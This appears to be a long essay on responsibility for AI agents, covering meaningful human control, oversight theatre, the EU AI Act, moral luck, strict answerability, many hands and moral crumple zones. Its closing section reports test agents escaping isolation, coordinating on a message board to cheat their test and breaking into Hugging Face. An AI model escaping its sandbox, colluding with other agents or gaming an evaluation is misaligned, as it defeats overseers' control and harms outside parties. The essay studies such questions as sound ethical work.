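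Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons. Baum and colleagues agree, and they also discuss a difficulty he raised. On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, anything that would make the world better is a reason for everyone. The student's trouble would then be a reason for the research leader, her colleagues and any stranger. So even if we know that the agent responds to this reason, we can't tell from that whose agent it is or who is responsible for it.

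Baum and colleagues reply that reasons enter the agenda through the principal's roles. The stranger may have some reason to help the student, but only the research leader has a supervisor's reason to do so. They concede that the theory therefore covers only cases where someone holds such a role. It suits the research leader well but is less helpful for the man who installs an agent to sort his bills, since being a tenant or a customer involves few duties he could use to decide how to direct it.

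Another reply would be to use only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible. The tracking condition would then establish just whether the system responds to the right considerations. Supporters of the theory have wanted more from tracking, but they would not lose much, because tracing already identifies a person.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a problem that remains even if everyone agrees on which reasons count, because these reasons may not favour a single best choice. Suppose one slot is left. A student wants to discuss a chapter, and a collaborator wants to discuss a joint paper. Perhaps neither meeting matters more than the other. They may not matter equally either, because if they did, any small advantage should decide between them, and it may not. If the student offered to bring coffee, the research leader might find the choice just as hard.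 (Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have discussed this pattern at length.)

Kozlovski argues that such cases make both tracking and tracing harder. Whichever meeting the agent books, something other than the balance of reasons must have decided the choice, such as which message arrived first. If the student asks the research leader why he lost out, she can explain why either choice was acceptable, but not why the agent made this one.

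This hardly matters for a single slot, and the agent could toss a coin. It matters if the agent faces a similar tie every day and always favours the collaborator, because those harmless choices add up to a policy that nobody adopted. Inspection can help because the research leader may notice the ties and decide how to break them, for instance by alternating. Other decisions would also be reasonable, but the agent could then track one that she had made herself.

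### An assistant for everything

Kuilman and colleagues ask whether anyone could have meaningful human control over a personal assistant that manages a large part of someone's life. They apply four properties that earlier work had derived from tracking and tracing:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a stated range of situations in which it operates, with the duties and prohibitions that apply there, and it stays within that range.
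- The people and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of their situation. The user knows roughly when the system does what, and the system takes account of the user's limits, so that she does not rely on it too much.
- The people have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
- Each of the system's actions has an explicit link to a human who is aware of being responsible.

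A driverless shuttle that circles a single campus could have all four. An AI personal assistant might arrange a visa, answer a letter and buy a present for a colleague in one morning. Kuilman and colleagues ask who should decide how wide the assistant's domain is and which duties apply in it, and they find no standard for assessing such an assistant.

They also point out that its designers must decide whether the assistant should pursue its user's advantage at other people's expense or give those people's interests some weight, and whether it should follow the preferences she has or the ones she ought to have. If it copies her habits, it may keep her in a bad routine or miss that her tastes have changed, but if it follows an idealised version of her, she may not understand what it does.

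People could give the assistant a narrower job. If it may only arrange meetings, the user can describe its domain on one page and add to the page as she gains experience. This would work, but companies advertise assistants that can do almost anything, and every new task gives the user more to write and inspect. Kuilman and colleagues expect such assistants to benefit some people rather than everyone. If control depends on writing and revising an agenda, those with the time and training to do it will probably benefit most.

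### Control gaps

Meaningful human control is meant to make systems safe enough and to ensure that somebody is responsible for them. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the important problem is safety. They deny that responsibility gaps exist, arguing that some harms are nobody's fault and that any blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about control gaps, which exist when an autonomous machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. In such cases, the machine's control over its actions falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate. Baum and colleagues adopt this description of the task.

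It lets people find a control gap before anyone suffers. The housing office has such a gap on the clerk's first morning, even if that day's ranking happens to be fair. Engineers and managers can also address the gap by giving the tool another field or the clerk another three hours.

But somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the research leader's case, the students bear most of the risk, but she writes the agenda. Closing the control gap also doesn't help people harmed by an acceptably safe system. The patient whose infection spread after the clinic's agent postponed her appointment may learn that the system met every reasonable standard and still want someone to explain what happened.

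### The illusion of control

An agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews look like control even if nobody reads them. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and regard it as the most immediate objection to their proposal. They have reason to worry, because people assigned to check the output of machines often do little checking.

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help them reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. In Poland, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which affected the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

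When reviewers rarely correct an AI system, they may be approving its output without checking it, or the system may rarely be wrong. To tell which, researchers have to insert mistakes deliberately. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see each image and judge it for themselves. When the suggestion was correct, they classified about 80 percent of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the most experienced group classified about 45 percent correctly and the least experienced about 20 percent.

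These studies are about people who approve single results, so we can learn less from them about someone who checks a week's log against an agenda she wrote. She may well pay more attention at first, but reading logs is dull, and she probably has other work.

Baum and colleagues claim only that their scheme makes the illusion easier to recognise. Giving reasons in an agenda and looking for patterns in a log involve more thought than ticking boxes and filing. A principal could also test whether she is paying attention, as airports test security staff by sometimes adding a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real suitcase. The secretary agent's log could occasionally include an invented refusal that violates the agenda. If the research leader misses these refusals three weeks in a row, she has very little control, even though she has an agenda.

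### What European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits and watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret and overrule its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The Article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. The oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

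These provisions are closer to tracing than to tracking, because they concern what the overseers understand and can do. Article 14 does not require the system itself to respond to the right reasons. The housing clerk can overrule any name on her list, so if her tool counts as high-risk, the dispute would be about whether she oversees it "effectively". That would be hard to argue if she spends only twelve seconds on each name.

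Baum and colleagues interpret Article 14 as requiring more. When an agent takes hundreds of small steps, "unexpected performance" may appear only in the overall pattern, so they think effective oversight has to include setting an agenda and inspecting the results against it. They leave open whether deploying an agent that cannot meet their requirements would violate Article 14. They also leave open whether a deployer who writes an agenda might modify the system so substantially that the law treats the deployer as a provider, with a provider's duties.

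An agent that only manages correspondence probably isn't high-risk under the Act. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They would let lower-risk applications advance faster, but call for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse". A deployment needs only one of these traits to qualify. The secretary agent works with little direction and sends letters that nobody can take back, so the recommendation could cover it even if Article 14 does not.

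The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. Independent evaluators could help with disputes like the one over "be generous to students", where neither the principal nor the provider is neutral.

The advisers say they want to safeguard human agency, and DG Humana asks whether they mean the agency of the operator, the overseer, or the person the system affects. A rule that protects one may not protect the others. Even if the housing office gave its clerk ten minutes for each name, the girl's family might still have no way to tell the clerk about the wheelchair.

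## Answering for harm one could not foresee

A principal can do everything that good oversight requires, and her agent may still do harm. Suppose the research leader picks a secretary agent with a good record. She forbids it to send unpublished work outside her group, tests it on invented requests, and reads its log every Friday. It keeps to the rule for a year. Then a colleague at another university sends her a manuscript for comments. In a long exchange with several people copied in, the agent mistakes an outsider for a member of the group and sends him the file. He works for a rival laboratory, which rushes to publish its own version of the result, and the colleague loses the credit for two years' work.

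The research leader is not to blame. We can assume that the agent's supplier isn't either, because it had tested the system on many thousands of such exchanges. When the colleague calls, the research leader could truthfully tell him that she did nothing wrong and hang up, but hardly anyone would think she owed him nothing more. It is harder to say what else she owes him, and why.

### The lorry driver

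The best-known example of blameless harm comes from Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observes that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. He calls the driver's feeling agent-regret.

Anyone who hears of the accident may wish that it had not happened. The driver also thinks that *he* did it, and often wants to make amends. His passenger may be just as shaken, but it would be odd for the passenger to ask the parents what he could do to make up for it. Agent-regret also differs from guilt, which involves believing that one has done wrong. The driver need not believe this, so he can still feel agent-regret even if it is proved that he drove perfectly. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought that people would have doubts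 about a driver who accepted this comfort too easily.

Agent-regret is less straightforward for someone who has delegated. The driver was at the wheel, while the research leader may have been away when the agent acted. But he regrets the unintended result of something he meant to do, which was to drive, and she likewise meant to let an agent answer her mail. Her connection to the harm is looser than his, but she still has a reason for regret that the colleague's other friends lack.

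The example belongs to a wider debate about moral luck. Moral luck arises when things beyond a person's control affect how others judge her, apparently with good reason. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, traces the modern debate mainly to Williams and Thomas Nagel, though he finds its philosophical elements at least as early as the Hellenistic period. Nagel imagined drivers who neglect their brakes. One who kills a child will blame himself far more than one who meets nobody on the road, although both were equally careless.

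A second research leader might have the same agent, the same rules and the same habit of reading the log on Fridays, but no outsider among her correspondents. Neither woman deserves blame, so luck has not made one worse than the other, but only the first has a colleague on the telephone to answer to.

Baum and colleagues point out that when a principal oversees an agent in advance, luck now comes in through whether her instructions happened to anticipate the cases that arose. They argue that she has to answer for the harm whether or not she was careless, and that her answer can then show whether a gap in the instructions was her fault. This is their reply to the temptation to treat an unlucky gap as proof of carelessness.

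### Taking responsibility

Agent-regret is a feeling, and a feeling does not by itself give anyone a duty. Susan Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) comes closer to one by describing an unnamed virtue. People who have it are willing to answer for what they do, and they take a generous view of what counts as their doing, particularly when this is to their disadvantage. A guest who trips on a loose step and breaks a vase shows this virtue by offering to pay, even though the host should have mended the step. Wolf likens the virtue to generosity. The colleague might find this unsatisfying, because he can't demand generosity and thinks he is entitled to more than a kind gesture.

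David Enoch comes closer to what the colleague wants in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012). He argues that the driver is not responsible for the death when it occurs, but can and should take responsibility for it afterwards. A person can do this only for what lies in the penumbra of her agency, the area just outside what she controls. The driver can take responsibility for this child's death but not for an accident in the next town. The leaked manuscript also seems to lie in the penumbra, since the research leader set the agent to work and it wrote on her behalf.

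Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) suggests that a person may be connected to something she did not control by what Goetze calls moral entanglement. Parents apologise when their son breaks a neighbour's window, even if they looked after him as well as anyone could, because their lives and duties are bound up with his. Goetze argues that people who design autonomous systems are similarly entangled with what those systems do, so they should take responsibility for harm that is not their fault. The idea extends naturally to a principal whose agent follows her priorities and writes in her name. But entanglement has to depend on facts like these and not on how attached she feels, because otherwise she could reduce what she owes the colleague by caring less.

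All this assumes that people can take on responsibility at will. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could write a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon might do. Maximilian Kiener objected in 2022 that this cannot work, because blame implies fault. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on whether she was careless, and volunteering for it doesn't change that.

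Kiener thinks, however, that people can take on a duty to explain, much as they take on duties by promising. A promise gives someone a new claim. If the research leader tells the colleague that she will answer for the leak, he too gains a claim, and she gives him some say in what happens next. Only people who took part in developing or using the system can do this, because the same offer from a stranger would be pointless and perhaps insulting.

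But if the colleague's claim depends on her offer, he has no claim until she makes it. Enoch and Kiener can reply that she may have a duty to make the offer, especially after serious harm. Even so, if she refuses, he can complain only that she failed to take responsibility for the leak. He can't yet ask her to answer for the leak itself, though that seems to be the more basic demand.

### A duty without fault

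Three claims about the lorry driver look plausible. He is not morally responsible for the child's death. He should apologise for it. And nobody can properly apologise for something he isn't responsible for. They cannot all be true. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) develops a puzzle of this kind, which he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox. Many philosophers accept the first claim because the driver could neither foresee nor prevent the accident and showed no other flaw in his conduct. Kiener rejects it and holds that the driver is genuinely responsible, though not to blame. (One could instead give up the apology and let the driver merely express sorrow, but the passenger can do that too.)

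In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener applies this view to AI and gives two conditions that together make someone morally answerable for a harm:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. The word "strict" comes from law, where it means that responsibility requires no intention, recklessness or negligence. Unlike someone who is strictly liable in law, a person who is strictly answerable can still avoid blame by showing that she took care.

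The driver meets the second condition because anyone who drives has to guard against collisions. The research leader meets it because she accepted the manuscript in confidence. She could not foresee this particular leak, but she knew that leaks happen and could have taken precautions against them.

To answer for the leak, the research leader has to acknowledge her part in it, explain why she let an agent handle such mail and what she did to protect it, and assure the colleague that she takes his loss seriously. A report of what happened, which an eyewitness could give, is not enough. Kiener holds that she owes the colleague this answer even if he has read the log and already knows that she was careful, because he is entitled to hear it from her. A stranger who learns of the leak has no such claim. Baum et al. add that the colleague keeps his claim even if nobody can work out why the agent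 mistook the outsider for a member of the group.

She can answer with a justification, showing that her instructions were adequate. If they were not, she can admit this and offer an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have known about the gap. If she can offer neither, she may be to blame. A victim can therefore demand an answer without yet knowing whether anyone was at fault, and at first victims usually do not know.

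Kiener's argument for the duty starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we can't act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, he has reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Kiener argues that after the accident, the next best thing for the driver must include answering to the child's family. If he called the death bad luck and walked away, he would disrespect them and so add another harm to the first.

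The father's case does not carry over easily to the driver's, because the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took every precaution he should have. Kiener replies that the outcome still falls short of what the precautions were meant to achieve. This seems right. The driver has reason to check his brakes only because he has reason not to kill anyone, and he still has that reason after checking them. But the step is open to dispute, and Kiener claims only that strict answerability best explains what we expect of the driver.

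### Shoemaker's objection

David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver has anything to answer for. On his view, a person is answerable for an outcome only if it reflects the quality of her judgement. One test is whether it makes sense for her to review how she made her decision and change something to prevent similar outcomes. A driver who never checks his mirrors should do this, but the blameless driver has nothing to change. The research leader also has nothing to change if her precautions were as good as they should have been.

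Shoemaker also argues that answerability requires access to the reasons against what one does, which means having both the ability and the opportunity to respond to them. The research leader understands why she shouldn't leak manuscripts, but she had no opportunity to respond to those reasons because she did not know that the agent was about to send one.

Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds. A situational opportunity is a chance to respond at the moment of acting, and she had none. A prior opportunity is a chance to take precautions against harm of that type, and she had a whole year of it. Forbidding the agent to send drafts was already a response to the reasons for confidentiality. Baum and colleagues adopt this reply and conclude that Shoemaker's objection fails. (Kiener is one of them, so their agreement is not independent support.)

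The reply does show that the lack of a last-minute chance is not enough to release her. It is weaker against the claim about judgement. Hart's drunken captain wasted his earlier opportunity, so the loss of his ship reflects badly on his judgement, but the research leader used hers well. Shoemaker could say that she is answerable for her precautions, which do reflect her judgement, and that once she has shown they were good, there is nothing left to discuss about the leak itself.

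But he would then have trouble with the second research leader, whose precautions were identical. If only precautions mattered, the colleague could demand an account from both women equally, but he can demand one only from the woman whose agent leaked his manuscript. The best explanation is that her duty arises partly from the harm. Shoemaker might accept this duty but call it decency, reserving "answerability" for what reflects a person's judgement. The disagreement would then be largely about how to use the word "answerability". Kiener's reply therefore seems to show that she owes the colleague an account, but not that owing one is a form of moral responsibility in Shoemaker's sense.

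### An explanation and a lost discovery

Although the colleague now has an explanation, the rival laboratory still has his discovery. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They identify people against whom he can press a claim but leave open who must compensate him and how.

An explanation is of some use to him. If the research leader confirms in writing when she received the manuscript and when the agent sent it out, he can show a journal that he had the result first. The explanation may also keep him from suspecting that she passed the manuscript on deliberately.

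Gardner's idea suggests that she owes more than words. If her reason to protect the manuscript persists after the leak, the next best thing is to limit the damage by asking the recipient to delete the file and telling the journal what happened. Likewise, the father in Gardner's example should try to take the children another day before he settles for an apology. Kiener says that answering is at least part of the next best thing, which allows that she may owe repair too. But asking a blameless person to make good a two-year loss is a much larger demand than asking her to spend an afternoon writing letters. It needs a further argument, perhaps that she benefited from the agent, or that she could have insured against such losses and he could not.

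Experience in medicine suggests that people still care about compensation after an apology. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, partly in the hope that apologies will reduce lawsuits. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) found no such reduction, and found that the laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who do not perform surgery. By contrast, Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell by about a third after the University of Michigan's health system began to disclose errors fully and offer compensation for them. That study only compared the periods before and after the change, so other factors may have contributed. Many of these patients also suffered from mistakes that were someone's fault, so they may have expected more than the colleague can.

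### The user who could not have checked

The research leader is a professional who has a log and knows how to read it. The man who installed an agent to sort his bills has no usable log. His neighbour, who is abroad, asks him to look after her post and scan anything urgent. The agent finds her medical bill among his files and sends it to his insurer with a query. Nothing in the product's description suggested that it might do this.

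Kiener holds that everyone involved in developing or using AI shares a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. What each person must do depends on their role and on the skills others can expect of them. A software engineer has to build in safeguards, while the user of a self-driving car has to stay within its prescribed limits and remain alert. By this standard the man's obligation was small, and he may have met it fully.

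Whether he had any opportunity to prevent the harm is less clear. He could have declined to install the agent, but anyone can avoid causing harm by doing nothing. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a man comes home and switches on his hall light, as he does every evening, and a freakish chain of events produces an electrical discharge that burns his neighbour. If declining to install the agent counts as a precaution, then so does leaving the light off. Burri, who writes about when people become liable to defensive harm, argues that it is hard to find a principled distinction between a conscientious driver and a homeowner like this one in what they could foresee. Neither could foresee the particular accident, and if being barely conceivable is enough to make an accident foreseeable, then the homeowner's was foreseeable too.

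Kiener's second condition draws a different line, based on what a person is obliged to guard against. Drivers have a recognised obligation to guard against collisions, but nobody has an obligation to guard against lightning from light switches. Such obligations are still taking shape for users of AI agents, so it helps to ask what the user owed the victim before he had an agent. The man was obliged to keep his neighbour's post private because he had agreed to look after it, and he could have kept her papers out of the folder that the agent searched. He therefore owes her a modest account that covers what he told the agent and which files it could open, and that includes an apology. If the agent had instead used material he had never seen to send false information to someone he had no dealings with, his case would be closer to that of the man with the light switch.

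In either case he can't explain why the agent did it. The supplier is much better placed to explain, and it owes the neighbour an explanation if guarding against such disclosures was part of its job. Baum and colleagues advise against deploying a system that nobody can properly oversee. That advice suits a university or a bank, but the man with the bills can hardly tell such a system from any other, so the duty to hold it back has to fall mainly on those who sell it.

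### When saying sorry is easier

If a blameless person owes only an account, people might come to find it easier to apologize than to take precautions. The research leader could stop spending an hour every Friday reading the log and keep an apology ready for the next person harmed. Companies already announce that they take full responsibility without saying what they will do differently.

Strict answerability has some protection against this, because the account has to be true. Kiener thinks that when everyone knows the person was not at fault, it may be enough for her to say briefly that, for instance, she did her best and the failure was beyond her control. But she can't honestly say this if she stopped reading the log, and once she admits that, she is open to blame. The protection works only if somebody can check the account. A victim who never sees the log has to take her word, and a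 person who is good at apologising may fare better than one who was careful.

An apology also changes what she has to do next. After the first leak, the research leader knows that the agent can misjudge who belongs to the group when many people are copied in. She might require it to ask her before sending attachments in such exchanges. If she changes nothing and the same thing happens in March, she can't tell the second colleague that nobody could have foreseen it. And if she lets the agent write the apology, the colleague who receives it will have good reason to doubt that she has thought about the leak at all.

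## Many people and many agents: shared responsibility and misplaced blame

So far only one person has had to answer for the leaked manuscript, but larger deployments involve more people. Suppose the agent belongs to the whole university. One office chose the product, another set its permissions, an outside company trained the model, and a technician switched off a warning that staff found annoying. When the colleague complains, each of them can truthfully say that the leak was mostly other people's doing.

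### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. He distrusted holding the minister responsible for everything, because this tends to become a ritual in which she accepts full responsibility and keeps her post. He also distrusted blaming the whole department, because that treats a clerk who protested the decision the same as one who signed it.

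The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum found the same problem in computing. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) she added three barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as a fact of nature, so nobody has to answer for any particular bug. People blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it does. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987.

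Calling a computer autonomous makes it even easier to blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use the word for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. If a company explains a deleted database by its agent's "autonomous nature", it draws attention away from whoever gave the agent permission to delete things. Medsker and Virmani also write that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's", which is contradictory as it stands.

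### Why responsibility is not a pie

Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility when learning machines do harm, rather than the responsibility gap that Matthias saw. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, for example, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and the user may all be answerable, because each contributed to it and had a duty to guard against such accidents.

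Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in arguing that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because others are responsible too. Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because other people's wrongdoing does not excuse their own.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

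Kiener accepts that the degree of responsibility depends on the size of the causal contribution, but theories of causation measure this size differently. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each contributed less than someone whose act would have been enough by itself. If it means making a difference, each contributed more, because the car would have stayed on the road if either had not acted. Kiener doesn't have to choose between these theories, because answerability is all or nothing. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, or mean that others should answer first, but the duty remains.

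This works for explanations but not for money. The colleague can get a full account from each of five people, but he can't recover his loss five times over. (The law has rules on joint liability for this.)

Kiener thinks an abundance of responsibility also creates a dilemma, because nobody has the means to hold dozens of people answerable, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that somebody can volunteer to take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold her answerable without injustice. This is useful, but the dilemma seems milder than he makes it. He accepts that it can be right to approach those with the greatest responsibility first, and a victim who does so isn't choosing arbitrarily. The victim still has to find out who contributed what, which is the problem Thompson raised.

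### Creator and creature

Medieval theologians had a more extreme case of two parties fully responsible for one thing, because they held that God is at work in everything creatures do. Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that the whole effect comes from both God and the creature, in different ways, rather than part from each. This account looks like a model for developers and their agents.

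*Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (Danks and Kirby 2024, republished in the National Catholic Reporter) applies this tradition differently, to an empty self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on its way to a passenger. It starts from the medieval distinction between intellect and will. On a rainy day, the intellect tells a person to take an umbrella, and the will picks the red one. The more the intellect settles, the less the person is responsible. On this account, developers supply the taxi's "intellect" when they choose how it learns and responds, and whatever they leave open falls to its "will". If the developers specified exactly how the taxi should behave at crossings, they are responsible for the accident. If the crossing had unusual markings and the taxi chose an option nobody expected, the taxi is responsible.

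This divides responsibility between the developer and the taxi, whereas Aquinas's two causes are each complete. Danks and Kirby grant that developers are not omniscient and that the parallel is inexact, and they disagree with each other about what should follow if the taxi is responsible. The argument is weakest in attributing a will to the taxi, since they say that such systems are essentially deterministic and that it seems odd to judge a machine that had no choice. An unexpected output is evidence that the developers couldn't predict the taxi, but a roulette wheel is also unpredictable and has no will. In the theology, the creature is a person who can sin and repent, and without such a person, the blame assigned to the taxi's will falls on nobody.

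The theologians also wanted to keep God free of blame for sin. Aquinas compares a sinful act to a limp. The power to move causes the walking, but a crooked leg causes the limp. In the same way, God causes the act, but the defect in it comes from the sinner. A developer who claims to have supplied only an AI agent's capability can't rely on this defence, because the developer also made the part that is defective.

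### Who could have stopped it

Logicians have tried to make the question of who is responsible precise enough to calculate. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider people who act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Write a₁, …, aₙ for their actions. Person i is responsible for a bad outcome if two things are true:

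- The actions a₁, …, aₙ led to the bad outcome.
- Given a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, person i had some other action that would have prevented it, whatever the people after her did.

If the outcome is bad and nobody meets both conditions, there is a responsibility gap. If several people meet both, there is diffusion of responsibility, in which each can blame the others.

Suppose a charity uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent pays a new supplier at the end of the day if at least two of three people have approved that supplier. The manager who deployed the agent decides first, then the user who wants the bill paid, then a reviewer. One new supplier is a fraud. The charity loses its money in four cases.

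| Deployer | User | Reviewer | Who could have guaranteed that the money was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | Clears | Clears | Nobody (gap) |
| Clears | Clears | Refuses | Nobody (gap) |
| Clears | Refuses | Clears | The reviewer |
| Refuses | Clears | Clears | The user and the reviewer (diffusion) |

If all three clear the fraud, there is a responsibility gap, because none of them had an action that guaranteed the money's safety. By the time the reviewer decides, two people have already cleared the payment, so she can't stop it. If either the user or the deployer had refused, the other could still have cleared it together with the reviewer. If only the deployer refuses, responsibility is diffused between the user and the reviewer, because either could have made the money safe by refusing. If the user had refused, only one person would have been left who could clear the payment.

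Oddly, the user and the reviewer are responsible only when the deployer is careful, even though they do exactly the same thing in both cases. His carelessness relieves them of responsibility, which Zimmerman's point about excuses rules out.

Second-order responsibility, a later idea from Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), partly repairs this. It falls on anyone who could have prevented the gap itself. If a conference assigns nobody to review a paper, no reviewer has failed, but the chair is responsible for there being no reviewer to hold responsible. In the charity example, the deployer and the user are both second-order responsible, because either could have avoided the gap by refusing, which would have left the final decision to the reviewer. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n people each act once, in order, someone is always responsible at some level up to n. They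 present this as a way to avoid diffusion of responsibility, but in the charity example responsibility is again spread between the deployer and the user.

The definition leaves out what people knew. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry hit his car from behind. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible because he could have driven on, but the lorry driver isn't, because by then he could not have stopped. If the lorry had been following too closely, its driver made that mistake before the model starts. Jiang and Naumov take their definition from the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, which Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 in order to reject it. In Fischer and Ravizza's driving lesson, Sally is responsible for a right turn that her instructor would have forced if she had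 not made it herself.

So the method finds people who had the power to prevent a harm, which helps to start an inquiry but isn't enough to conclude one. It also makes it tempting to let one person decide everything, since that is the surest way to avoid both gaps in responsibility and its diffusion. If the charity paid a supplier if and only if the reviewer approved, she alone would be responsible for every loss. The rule would look flawless on paper even if she had only twelve seconds to check each bill.

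### The safety driver

In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, a human operator with limited control over a technical system takes the blame, which protects the system.

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the case most often discussed under this name. The test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and, some months earlier, had cut the crew from two people to one.

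The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could steer and brake at any time. She was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. The Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her with less force. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

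Vasquez doesn't fit the idea perfectly, because she had a brake pedal and her only job was to watch the road. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them, and Uber had left her to do it alone. The pie model misleadingly suggests that the more the driver was to blame, the less Uber was. If responsibility does not divide in this way, her guilt doesn't show whether the engineers, or the managers who cut the crew, were also to blame. Prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons to charge only her, but anyone who concludes from the verdict that she alone was responsible for the crash is blaming her for what others did too.

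Companies can create the same position deliberately. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) discusses advice from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group to name a human accountable for every decision. It warns that the person named may be the nearest employee, who signed off on a system she had little power to stop. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group also advise companies to govern the whole system, including its developers, but that is much harder than naming someone.

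### "They're asking me"

Most people in this position have to answer to customers rather than a court. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could overrule their software and expected to answer for the diagnosis. But the five finance workers had to relay loan decisions that an automated system had made. One said of customers who had been refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

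The finance workers often couldn't explain loan decisions to customers. One recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could say was that he was sorry and didn't know why. Others saw people refused regardless of what had caused their bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, and had few ways to add the cause to the file. The workers wanted to be able to tell customers what would have to change for them to get approved.

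The systems set a default that the managers and shift workers could depart from, but one recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why to the team, while nobody had to explain following one. That gives people a reason to follow a recommendation they doubt, and if it turns out badly, they can be blamed because they were formally free to refuse.

Lee and colleagues call the mismatch an accountability-authority asymmetry, because workers remain accountable for outcomes that the system now has the authority to decide. The study is small and they chose the three fields for contrast, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is. Every worker who only relayed decisions was in finance, so the effect of the role is hard to separate from that of the industry. Many of the systems were also much simpler than today's AI agents.

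Under Kiener's conditions, the loan officer isn't answerable for the refusal, because she didn't cause it and had no power to guard against a bad one. Her job still requires her to explain it. Whoever chose the system and its criteria is answerable, but the customer can reach only the loan officer, so it helps the customer little that many other people are responsible.

### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access, found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board to help each other cheat and that 700 joined the attack.

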